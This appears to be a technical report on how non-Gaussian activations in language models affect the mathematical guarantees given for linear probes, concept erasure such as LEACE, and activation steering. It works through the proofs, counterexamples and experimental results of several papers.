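# Non-Gaussian activations in language models and the guarantees offered for probes, concept erasure and steering

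## What a guarantee about activations says and what the Gaussian assumption adds

For each token (a word or a piece of one), every stage of a large language model computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Activations contain much information about the text, such as its language, its grammar and whether it is an insult. Researchers use them in three ways. Probing means training a simple classifier, the probe, to predict from an activation whether some concept is present. Concept erasure means editing activations so that the concept can no longer be predicted from them. Steering means changing activations while the model runs, in order to change its output.

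Many of these methods come with theorems. One guarantees that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on the edited activations. Another guarantees that a steering step moves at least a chosen share of toxic activations to the side of a probe classified as harmless. Some of the proofs assume that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, while others do not. Activations in real models are often far from Gaussian, and how much this weakens a guarantee depends on where its proof uses the assumption.

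### Layers, heads and the residual stream

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the decoder-only transformer as the standard architecture behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, although OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4 and GPT-5. This kind of model predicts each token from the tokens before it. It first maps each token to a fixed vector, called an embedding, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between tokens, using several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes weights for the current and earlier tokens, uses them to average projections of those tokens' vectors, and adds the result to the current token's vector. The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately and adds its result to that vector.

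Because these components only ever add, the vector for a token is a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this sum, the residual stream, as the channel through which all layers communicate. With the normalisation steps folded in, as in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \sum_{c} \Delta h_c^{(\ell')},$$

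where $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $\Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$ is the contribution of component $c$ (a head or the feed-forward part) in layer $\ell'$. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

An activation can come from a single attention head or from the residual stream. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Llama-2 as having 32 layers of 32 heads, with 128 coordinates per head. The model's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. The paper's method edits head activations, while many other methods edit the residual stream. A histogram of residual-stream coordinates does not show whether a theorem about heads applies.

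A language model computes each activation deterministically from the text, so the randomness in a distribution of activations comes from the choice of text. The activations of Llama-2, for example, have no distribution until someone specifies the texts, the token positions and the layer. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) draws a string at random and has the model encode it as a vector. It notes in a footnote that this random vector is discrete, while a Gaussian is continuous. The Gaussian assumption is therefore strictly false for every language model, so it can only be useful as an approximation, which must be close enough for the conclusion someone wants to draw.

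### Probing, erasing and steering toxicity

Singh and colleagues took sentences that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic and recorded the last-layer activation of GPT-2 (large) at each sentence's final token, the only position where the activation depends on the whole sentence. The activations for each label follow a class-conditional distribution, with mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$ for toxic sentences and mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ for non-toxic ones.

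A linear probe computes a score $\theta^\top x + \vartheta$ for an activation $x$ and classifies the sentence as toxic when the score is at least zero, so the boundary between the two classes is a hyperplane. The weights $\theta$ can come from logistic regression, as in the method of Nguyen and colleagues, or from the difference of means $\mu_1 - \mu_0$.

Erasure replaces $x$ with $Wx + b$, where the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ are chosen to produce linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the label does better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. Setting every activation to zero would achieve this but would also destroy all other information. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) instead finds the smallest edit that achieves guardedness. Erasure may still be the wrong tool for toxicity. Singh and colleagues warn that a model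 without the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text could generate more toxic text.

Steering pushes activations towards one side. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses the simplest version, which adds a multiple of a fixed vector, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a difference of means (here $\mu_0 - \mu_1$, to move away from toxicity) and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction, whereas an affine map $Wh + b$ can also stretch and shear the cloud of activations. Singh and colleagues apply their affine map only to toxic activations. Labels are not available during generation, so they edit an activation whenever it is closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one.

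### Mean, covariance and the Gaussian

The activation of a randomly drawn text is a random vector $X$ with mean $\mu = \mathbb{E}[X]$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[(X-\mu)(X-\mu)^\top]$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of coordinates. A linear projection $u^\top X$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and a probe's score is a linear projection plus a constant. For a distribution of any shape with finite variance, the projection has mean $u^\top\mu$ and variance $u^\top\Sigma u$, and much of the theory relies only on these two formulas.

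For a single number $Y$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the excess kurtosis is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{Y-m}{s}\right)^4\right] - 3,$$

which is 0 for a Gaussian. It measures how extreme the tails are. People have often read it as a measure of how pointed the peak is, a mistake that Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, tried to put to rest. Suppose 99% of texts give a value from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the remaining 1% give a value from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10, both centred on zero. The excess kurtosis of the mixture is about 73.5, even though 99 values in 100 look perfectly ordinary.

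A random vector $X$ is multivariate Gaussian if $u^\top X$ is Gaussian for every vector $u$. When the covariance $\Sigma$ is invertible, the density of $X$ is proportional to $\exp\left(-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right)$, so points of equal density form ellipsoids around the mean $\mu$. Proofs that assume Gaussian activations rely almost entirely on three consequences of this definition.

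A Gaussian distribution is completely determined by its mean and covariance. If toxic and non-toxic activations are both Gaussian and an edit gives them the same mean and covariance, their distributions become identical, and no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart. Without the Gaussian assumption, matching the mean and covariance does not guarantee this, even in one dimension. For example, if non-toxic activations are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and toxic activations are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the means and variances match, but a classifier that checks whether the value is exactly $\pm 1$ is correct with probability 1.

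Jointly Gaussian variables with zero correlation are independent, so under joint Gaussianity an edit that removes every correlation with some direction also removes all information about it. Two variables that are each Gaussian but not jointly Gaussian can be uncorrelated and still dependent. For example, let $X$ be a standard Gaussian and let $Y$ be $X$ or $-X$, depending on a fair coin toss. Both are Gaussian and their correlation is zero, but each determines the other's absolute value. A yes-or-no label such as toxicity can never be jointly Gaussian with anything, so zero covariance with a label doesn't guarantee independence, even when the activations are exactly Gaussian. If $X$ is a standard Gaussian activation and the label is "toxic" exactly when $|X| > 1$, their covariance is zero, but the activation determines the label completely.

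The Gaussian also supplies exact probabilities for a probe's score. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian,

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta^\top X + \vartheta < 0) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\theta^\top\mu + \vartheta}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}\right).$$

If the scores are Gaussian, their mean must be 1.64 standard deviations below the boundary at zero for 95% of them to fall below it. If they are not Gaussian, the failure rate depends on the shape of their distribution. With the heavy-tailed mixture above, only 1.4% of scores would cross the boundary at that margin, so the 95% guarantee holds. At a margin of five standard deviations, the same mixture fails about once in 400 cases, while the Gaussian formula gives once in 3.5 million. Suppose instead that 10% of the scores are in a small cluster three standard deviations above the mean and the rest are a third of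 a standard deviation below it. The excess kurtosis is only about 5, but at the 1.64 margin 10% of the scores cross the boundary, twice the 5% that the guarantee allows. The size of the kurtosis alone therefore doesn't show whether a 95% guarantee holds.

Elliptical distributions keep part of this. Their density is also constant on concentric ellipsoids, but it may fall off more slowly with distance, as in the multivariate $t$ distribution. All projections of one elliptical distribution have the same shape up to shift and scale, so if the variance is finite, a proof about tail probabilities often still works with $\Phi$ replaced by another function. The mean and covariance still determine the distribution if we know how the density falls off. However, uncorrelated parts of the vector can be dependent, because one part can affect the spread of the other even though it does not affect its mean.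 Every elliptical distribution is also symmetric about its centre, which rules out the small off-centre cluster.

The phrase "Gaussian activations" is also ambiguous, because it can describe the activations within each class or all the activations pooled together. If toxic and non-toxic activations are each Gaussian with different means, the pooled activations are a mixture of the two and are not Gaussian. Evidence against normality in pooled text therefore does not refute a theorem that assumes normality within each class.

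### Four things a guarantee can be about

Some guarantees concern how a classifier labels an activation. Nguyen and colleagues choose an edit so that, under their Gaussian assumption, their probe classifies the edited activation as desirable with probability at least $1-\gamma$, for a small tolerance $\gamma$. This is the same probe they used to design the edit. If it had learned to detect swear words, the model could still produce a politely worded threat without violating the guarantee.

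Linear guardedness concerns the information left in the activation. It is stronger in one respect, because it covers all linear predictors, including those that nobody has trained. It does not cover nonlinear predictors, and Singh and colleagues state that these may still recover the concept.

Some erasure and steering methods also minimise the size of the edit. Belrose and colleagues minimise the mean squared distance between the original and the edited activation among all affine maps that achieve guardedness, and Singh and colleagues use the same criterion for steering. Nguyen and colleagues minimise a distance between the two distributions, computed from their means and covariances. All three groups hope that a small edit will leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. This is plausible, but it does not follow from a proof that the edit is the smallest possible.

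Most users care about the text a model produces, but few theorems cover it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the steering strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Their proof is for a simplified model in which each context has a freely adjustable vector, each concept is a separate set of tokens, and training has succeeded perfectly. They also check the predictions on eleven language models.

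Singh and colleagues measured the toxicity and fluency of the generated text, neither of which follows from their theorems. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and scored their toxicity with an automatic rater. The score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.39 to 0.33 when they matched the means and to 0.29 when they also matched the covariances. Fluency worsened, with perplexity under a larger model rising from 24.66 to 28.00 and 30.7 respectively.

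The rest of the model still has to process the edited activation. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that activations occupy distinct regions and that the model's layers tend to pull perturbed activations back towards them. The next few layers could therefore partly undo an edit that changes a probe's output. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that after steering with a random vector, the activation almost surely equals none that a prompt can produce, so a probe trained on ordinary text is being applied to something outside its training data. However, the steered activation can still lie very close to one that a prompt can produce.

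### Population statements and estimated moments

The mean and covariance in most theorems are those of the population, the full distribution of texts, which researchers can only estimate from samples. For their experiments on large models, Belrose and colleagues fitted the eraser on a sample of $2^{22}$ tokens, about 4.2 million, and evaluated it on another sample of the same size. The theorem gives exact guardedness for the distribution whose moments went into the formula, so on fresh text guardedness holds only approximately. Nguyen and colleagues estimate their moments from the training examples that a head's probe flags as undesirable, then treat a Gaussian with exactly those moments as the true distribution. Their $1-\gamma$ does not account for estimation error.

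The error may not be small, since a covariance matrix has 8,256 distinct entries for a head with 128 coordinates and about 8.4 million for a residual stream with 4,096. Heavy tails also increase the error. For $n$ independent samples with variance $\sigma^2$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, the sample variance has a variance of roughly $\sigma^4(2+\kappa)/n$. The mixture from before has $\kappa$ of about 73.5, so estimating its variance equally well takes nearly 38 times as many samples as for a Gaussian. Heavy tails can therefore affect the results of applying a theorem that makes no Gaussian assumption, because the quantities put into it are estimated from samples.

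The rest of this report first works through the proofs for probes, erasure, and steering with a stated probability, to find where they use the Gaussian assumption, if at all. It then covers measurements of real activations, first of single coordinates, a few of which reach values so far above the rest that researchers call them massive activations, and then of the joint distribution. Normality tests and editing experiments follow, then guarantees that assume no particular distribution shape, and finally the conclusion.

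## Proofs about probes and the directions they find

A linear probe for toxicity needs a direction in activation space, and the standard way to choose one comes from a theorem about Gaussians. Suppose toxic activations are Gaussian with mean $\mu_1$, non-toxic ones are Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$, and both classes have the same invertible covariance $\Sigma$. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities measures how strongly an activation $x$ points to toxicity:

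$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \tfrac12(x-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_0) - \tfrac12(x-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_1) = (\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\left(x-\frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right).$$

The quadratic terms $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ cancel because the classes share a covariance, which leaves a linear score with direction $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu = \mu_1-\mu_0$ is the difference of means. Linear discriminant analysis uses this direction.

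The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ can change the direction substantially. Suppose toxicity raises the mean of one coordinate by 1 and leaves the mean of a second unchanged, and within each class both have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$, but the adjusted direction is proportional to $(1, -0.9)$, because subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first cancels noise that the two share. With equally common classes, using the adjusted direction lowers the error rate from 31% to 13%.

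If the Gaussian assumption holds, no classifier makes fewer errors than this score with the right threshold. The score also has the highest possible chance of ranking a random toxic sentence above a random non-toxic one, which is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Under the same assumption, adding the logarithm of the prior odds to the score and applying the logistic function gives the exact probability that the sentence is toxic.

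### Logistic regression and the difference of means

Most probes come from logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy without computing a mean or a covariance. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove that it still finds the same direction as linear discriminant analysis when the classes are Gaussian. They studied how Meta's Llama-2 models represent true and false statements, and proposed mass-mean probing, which uses the difference of means, as a simple alternative to logistic regression. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, they also multiply this difference by the inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, which turns the mass-mean probe into linear discriminant analysis.

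Their Theorem F.1 assumes unlimited data and Gaussian activations, with mean $\theta$ for true statements, mean $-\theta$ for false ones, and covariance $\Sigma$ for both. The proof first whitens the activations by multiplying them by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which gives both classes equal spread in every direction. The classes then differ only along the line through their means, so the optimal logistic regression direction is $\Sigma^{-1/2}\theta$, which becomes $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ in the original coordinates. The theorem as printed restricts the weights to length 1, and under that restriction the best direction would generally be different. Ordinary logistic regression has no such restriction, and its optimum is exactly $2\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, so the theorem's conclusion about the direction still holds.

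The theorem's assumption of unlimited data matters as much as its assumption that activations are Gaussian. When there are fewer training examples than coordinates, some hyperplane usually separates the training classes perfectly, and logistic regression without a penalty then moves towards the hyperplane with the widest margin. A trained probe can therefore find a different direction from the theorem's even when activations are exactly Gaussian.

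### What holds without the Gaussian assumption

Linear discriminant analysis has a second justification, which needs only means and covariances. Project the activations onto a direction $w$ and compare the squared distance between the class means with the variance within the classes:

$$\frac{(w^\top\Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w} \le \Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and equality holds exactly when $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. This direction therefore maximises Fisher's variance ratio for any distribution with finite variance. If the class covariances differ, their weighted average replaces $\Sigma$ and the result still holds. The square root of the maximum, $D$, is the number of within-class standard deviations between the two class means along this direction.

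Even when $D$ is large, the error rate depends on the shape of the score distributions. If $D = 4$ and the threshold is midway between the class means, it lies two standard deviations from each. Gaussian scores then give an error rate of $\Phi(-2)$, about 2.3%. If we know only the mean and variance of each class's scores, Cantelli's inequality allows an error rate of up to $1/(1+2^2)$, or 20%. A class can reach this limit if a fifth of its scores lie at the threshold and the rest lie half a standard deviation from the mean, on the side away from the threshold.

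Heavy tails do not necessarily bring the error near 20%. If the scores in each class follow a $t$ distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose kurtosis is infinite, the error rate at $D = 4$ is 2.0%, slightly lower than for a Gaussian. Heavy tails distort the probabilities much more. If the class means are $-2$ and $+2$, the standard deviation is 1 and the classes are equally common, the Gaussian formula gives a sentence that scores 10 odds of $e^{40}$ to 1 in favour of toxicity, a number with 18 digits. The correct odds are about 5 to 1, because with heavy tails such an extreme score is only slightly more surprising for a harmless sentence than for a toxic one. At a score of 2 the correct odds are 289 to 1. A sentence that scores 2 should therefore rank above one that scores 10, so the linear score no longer gives the best ranking, although the midpoint is still the best threshold.

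Linear discriminant analysis can also find a poor direction. Suppose one coordinate is Gaussian within each class, with means $\pm1$ and variance 1. A second coordinate is always positive for toxic sentences and always negative for the others, with size 1 in 99% of cases and 100 in the remaining 1%. The sign of the second coordinate classifies every sentence correctly. However, its rare large values give it a variance of about 97, so linear discriminant analysis weights it 49 times less than the first coordinate and misclassifies about 15% of sentences. The direction it finds still maximises Fisher's ratio. Logistic regression with enough data would converge to the direction of the second coordinate, so the agreement in Theorem F.1 also fails.

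Some results weaken less when activations are not Gaussian. When two Gaussian classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms do not cancel and the boundary is curved, which gives quadratic discriminant analysis. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, built such a probe for grammatical attributes such as tense, using word vectors in 36 languages from BERT, an early transformer, and from fastText, an older method. They chose the Gaussian for convenience, because dropping coordinates from it leaves another Gaussian whose mean and covariance are the remaining entries. A single fit therefore provided a probe for every subset of BERT's 768 coordinates.

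Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used the probe's log-likelihood on held-out words to put a lower bound on the information that a subset of coordinates carries about the attribute. Apart from sampling error, the bound is valid whatever the true distribution is. They concede that the vectors are unlikely to be Gaussian, which makes the bound looser. Their estimates began to fall after they had added a certain number of coordinates, although the true information cannot fall when coordinates are added.

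### From correlations to the effects of edits

A probe's score describes how a label varies with activations across existing texts. Steering depends on how the model's output responds when someone changes an activation and leaves the text alone. Write $H$ for the activation and $F(H)$ for an output that the rest of the model computes from it, such as the log-probability of an answer. If $H$ is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and $F$ is smooth and does not grow too fast, Stein's lemma connects the two:

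$$\operatorname{cov}(H, F(H)) = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla F(H)].$$

In one dimension, the lemma follows from integration by parts. The standard Gaussian density $\varphi$ satisfies $x\varphi(x) = -\varphi'(x)$, so $\mathbb{E}[X F(X)] = -\int F\varphi' = \int F'\varphi = \mathbb{E}[F'(X)]$. Other densities do not satisfy the first equation. Multiplying both sides of the lemma by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the slope of a linear regression on the left and the average gradient on the right. Someone could therefore compute the average effect of a small push in any direction just by observing activations and outputs. The slope is causal because $F$ is the model's actual computation. A regression on human labels would not have this meaning.

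Stein's lemma assumes that the activations pooled across classes are Gaussian. This can't be true if each class is Gaussian, as linear discriminant analysis assumes, and the class means differ. For example, if two equally common Gaussian classes have means four standard deviations apart, the pooled scores have two peaks and an excess kurtosis of $-1.28$, compared with 0 for a Gaussian.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, work out what is left of the lemma for other distributions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, out of many thousands. Researchers often pick features to steer or delete because they correlate with some behaviour. Guo and colleagues compare the change that a linear probe predicts for an edit, $\rho$, with the edit's first-order effect,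 $\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)]$, where $\Delta(H)$ is the edit. For every distribution with finite second moments, given a matching condition on the gradient and the edit, they prove that

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e .$$

The Stein residual $s$ is the only term that Gaussianity removes. It is zero if $H$ is Gaussian with invertible covariance, or if $F$ is linear. In one of their examples, $H$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability and $F(x) = x^3$. The regression line through the two points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both.

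The omitted-variable term $c$ appears when the edit moves different coordinates from those that vary with the probe's score. If two coordinates are always equal and the model uses only the second, a probe on the first gives a slope of 1, but editing the first changes nothing. This happens even if the coordinates are Gaussian. The last term, $e$, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. It is zero for a fixed steering vector, but it can matter for ablation, which sets a feature to zero and so makes a bigger edit where the feature is more active.

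The first-order effect is itself an approximation. In the paper's ablation example, $H$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability, $F(x) = x^2/4$, and the edit sets $H$ to zero. The probe correctly predicts the average change of $-\tfrac12$, while the gradient predicts $-1$.

Guo and colleagues also prove that the same correlations can be consistent with an edit having an effect of any size and either sign. This happens when the edit leaves the span of the observed activation differences, because one can then add to $F$ a linear function that is zero on every observed activation and has any slope along the edit. A Gaussian with invertible covariance has no unobserved directions, but the activation differences in a sample of $n$ texts span at most $n-1$ dimensions. Each group of prompts in the experiments had at most eleven prompts, and nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the observed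 span. Researchers who have the model's weights can avoid this problem by computing the gradient directly.

The gap was large in all four models they tested, which ranged from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. The median ratio of the first-order effect of steering to the probe's coefficient was between 2.8% and 4.6%. The gradient predicted the measured effect almost exactly for small steps, but was usually off by more than half for steps of five times a feature's maximum activation. When they ablated single features, the gradient had the right sign in 91–97% of the cases with any effect, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe's figure is low partly because the probe read only the last token. It therefore predicted no change for features active only at earlier tokens, and a prediction of zero counted as a wrong sign.

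The Stein residual's median size was 58–92% of the probe's coefficient, depending on the model. This estimate is noisy because the groups were so small, and in simulations the paper's intervals for the residual contained the true value only 82–84% of the time. The omitted-variable term was 41–59% of the coefficient, so correlation and effect would probably still have differed widely if the activations had been Gaussian.

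### Whether the best probe is the best steering vector

Marks and Tegmark had already found that probes with similar accuracy can differ in how well they steer a model. They shifted activations in Llama-2 to make it treat false statements as true, and measured the result on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model becomes as confident as it is for true statements. They learned the directions from statements about cities and tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.58 and 0.55, and logistic regression was better at making the model treat true statements as false.

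Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between these two kinds,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

A large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means, and a smaller one adjusts more for the covariance. $\lambda$ cannot be zero because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than coordinates has no inverse, so the experiment never tests the exact direction in the Gaussian theorem. The experiment compared 14 directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness (questions with true and false answers) and sentiment (Yelp reviews). To make the comparison fair, it measured each direction's steering effect at the strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by a fixed amount.

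In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best with $\lambda$ near $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. Its AUROC was then 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the difference of means. When the test was repeated at ten depths in each model, the best range for steering lay at or above the best range for probing in 59 of 60 cases.

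The penalty depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at $\tau$ steered 21–64% as strongly as the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction did 27–56% better. That gain disappeared in two of the three models when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering.

This result can occur even when activations are Gaussian. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, the classes are exactly Gaussian and the best probe gives the second coordinate a weight of $-0.9$ to cancel noise. Steering along that direction would lower the second coordinate, even though toxicity does not lower it on average. Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple version of this idea, in which only the part of a push along $\Delta\mu$ affects behaviour. Its predictions correlated with the measured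 steering curves at 0.91 or higher in every case, although it underestimated many effects in Gemma and some for sentiment. A proof that a probe is optimal therefore gives little reason to steer with it, even if the proof's assumptions hold.

This result does not contradict Stein's lemma. Under the lemma, the covariance-adjusted direction is the average gradient, so no other small push of the same length raises the output faster on average. The lemma concerns covariance with the model's own output, whereas the experiment took its directions from dataset labels and held side effects constant instead of length.

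### How much other proofs need the Gaussian

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned models to detect steering vectors added to their residual stream. To argue that models can learn this, the paper treats the variation between prompts as Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$. Activations with and without the vector $\alpha v$ are then two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, so the best detector is again linear discriminant analysis, with separation $D = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$.

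They predicted from this that detection would rise sharply with strength and would depend on the vector's direction, not its length. Both predictions held. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was near zero below strength 1 and above 90% at strength 2, and the model wrongly flagged only 6% of random vectors of matching length. These results are weak evidence that activations are Gaussian, because the formula for $D$ uses only the covariance. A linear detector tuned to certain directions would also behave similarly under many other distributions.

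Genesis steering computes the difference of means from a model's own fine-tuning data. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, use symmetry to prove that this vector gives the shortest route across the boundary between refusing and complying. They assume that the pooled activations have an elliptical distribution and that a hyperplane perpendicular to one principal axis of the ellipsoid separates the classes perfectly. Flipping the sign of any other principal coordinate then changes neither the density nor the class. Those coordinates therefore average to zero in both classes, and the difference of means lies along the remaining axis.

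This argument works for tails of any weight, as long as the means exist. The assumption about the hyperplane is more restrictive. Bodin and colleagues call it mild because the principal axis can be one with little variance, but a boundary has no obvious reason to line up with any principal axis. If the hyperplane is tilted, with normal vector $n$, the difference of means $\Delta\mu$ of an elliptical distribution points along $\Sigma n$. The shortest route across the hyperplane is then along $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, the direction of linear discriminant analysis.

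Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, rely on the Gaussian more than they suggest. Their method multiplies activations by a large random matrix, shrinks the negative results by a factor $s$, adds a difference of means in the new space and maps back. The aim is to use differences between classes that do not show up in the original means. In their model, each activation is a sum of many independent features plus noise, and each feature is Gaussian within each class. With a further regularity assumption about projections, they prove that the extra signal in the new space, $v_{\text{res}}$, satisfies

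$$\|v_{\text{res}}\|^2 \ge \left(\frac{1-s}{2}\right)^2\left(\tfrac12\kappa^2\Delta_\sigma^2 - \|\Delta\mu\|^2\right),$$

where $\Delta_\sigma$ is the total difference in feature variances between the classes and $\kappa$ is a constant. If the difference of means is large, the right-hand side is negative and the bound is empty.

Pham and colleagues say they assume Gaussianity for tractability and that their qualitative claim needs only second moments that differ between classes. That is not enough for this method, because the extra signal depends on the average absolute value of each projection, which the mean and variance determine for a Gaussian but not in general. Suppose one class has mean zero, and the other is exactly zero half the time and twice a draw from the first class otherwise. The second class has double the covariance, but every projection has the same average absolute value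 in both, so the extra signal is zero. This kind of exception is plausible, since accounts of how language models store concepts often involve features that are inactive in many texts. The method may still work where the proof does not apply. In tests that steered every token, it produced more successful jailbreaks than a standard baseline in every model, by up to about 6 percentage points.

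## Proofs about erasure and about matching means and covariances

Linear discriminant analysis finds a concept from a difference of means and a covariance. The same two quantities give the smallest edit that hides the concept from linear predictors. *LEACE* derives this edit from a theorem that a concept is hidden from linear predictors (linear guardedness) exactly when the mean activation is the same in every class. The theorem assumes nothing about the distribution except that the means exist.

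The proof has two directions. Suppose first that toxic and non-toxic activations share a mean $\mu$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss $L$ over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. With $Z$ for the label, every linear predictor therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta^\top X+\vartheta, Z)] \ge \mathbb{E}[L(\theta^\top\mu+\vartheta, Z)],$$

and the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess. For the other direction, suppose a constant guess is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy. The loss must then have zero slope in the weights at $\theta = 0$. If a share $p$ of sentences is toxic ($Z=1$) and the rest are not ($Z=0$), the best constant guess gives every sentence probability $p$, and the slope is

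$$\mathbb{E}[(p-Z)X] = -\operatorname{cov}(X,Z) = -p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

This is zero only if the class means are equal. The same line shows that the means are equal exactly when the activation and the label have zero covariance.

The theorem covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose non-toxic activations are always 0, while toxic ones are 1 in nine cases out of ten and $-9$ in the tenth. Both means are 0, so logistic regression with unlimited data gives the activation zero weight. But a linear classifier with a threshold at one half labels 95% of sentences correctly if the classes are equally common.

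### Whitening, projecting and unwhitening

Many affine maps make the class means equal. The one that changes activations least is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW(x-\mu), \qquad W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all activations pooled across classes, and $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. Multiplying $x-\mu$ by $W$ whitens it, which gives it equal variance in every direction. The projection $P$ keeps only the part of the whitened activation that correlates with the label, and $W^{+}$ converts this part back to the original scale. The eraser then subtracts it.

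With two classes and an invertible covariance, the formula becomes

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu .$$

The numerator is the score from linear discriminant analysis, up to scale. The eraser therefore measures the concept along the best probing direction and removes it along the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker compared these two directions for steering.

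In the earlier example of two coordinates with correlation 0.9, toxicity changes the mean of only the first. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.9 times the second, plus a constant, which keeps the part of the first that can be predicted from the second. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which here would set the first coordinate to a constant. If the classes are equally common, the mean squared size of the edit is 0.44 for LEACE and 1.25 for the orthogonal projection.

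No smaller affine edit removes the correlation with the label. The eraser subtracts from each coordinate its linear regression on the discriminant score, which leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the score. The remainder is also uncorrelated with the label, because the score contains everything that a linear function of the activation can predict about the label. A regression residual is also the closest variable to the original that is uncorrelated with the score. This is true of each coordinate and of every weighted sum of coordinates, so the same eraser is optimal for every norm that comes from an inner product.

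The argument uses only variances and covariances, so it holds for any distribution with finite second moments. With squared-error loss, it also covers numerical labels, such as a toxicity rating.

The adjustment for covariance made a large difference when *LEACE* tested removing part-of-speech information from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B. With the adjustment, the model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Spectral attribute removal, an earlier method that also achieves guardedness but ignores correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

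### What Gaussian classes would add

If toxic and non-toxic activations are Gaussian with the same covariance, no probe can distinguish them after LEACE. LEACE applies the same affine map to both classes, which keeps their covariances equal, and it makes their means equal, so the two Gaussians become identical.

The equal covariances matter as much as the Gaussian shape. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with mean 0, but the variance is 1 for non-toxic activations and 4 for toxic ones. The means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. If the classes are equally common, a rule that labels an activation toxic when $|x| > \sqrt{\tfrac{8}{3}\ln 2} \approx 1.36$, the point where the two densities cross, is right 66% of the time. With 128 such independent coordinates, the size of one attention head in Llama-2, a threshold on the activation's norm makes fewer than one error in a million.

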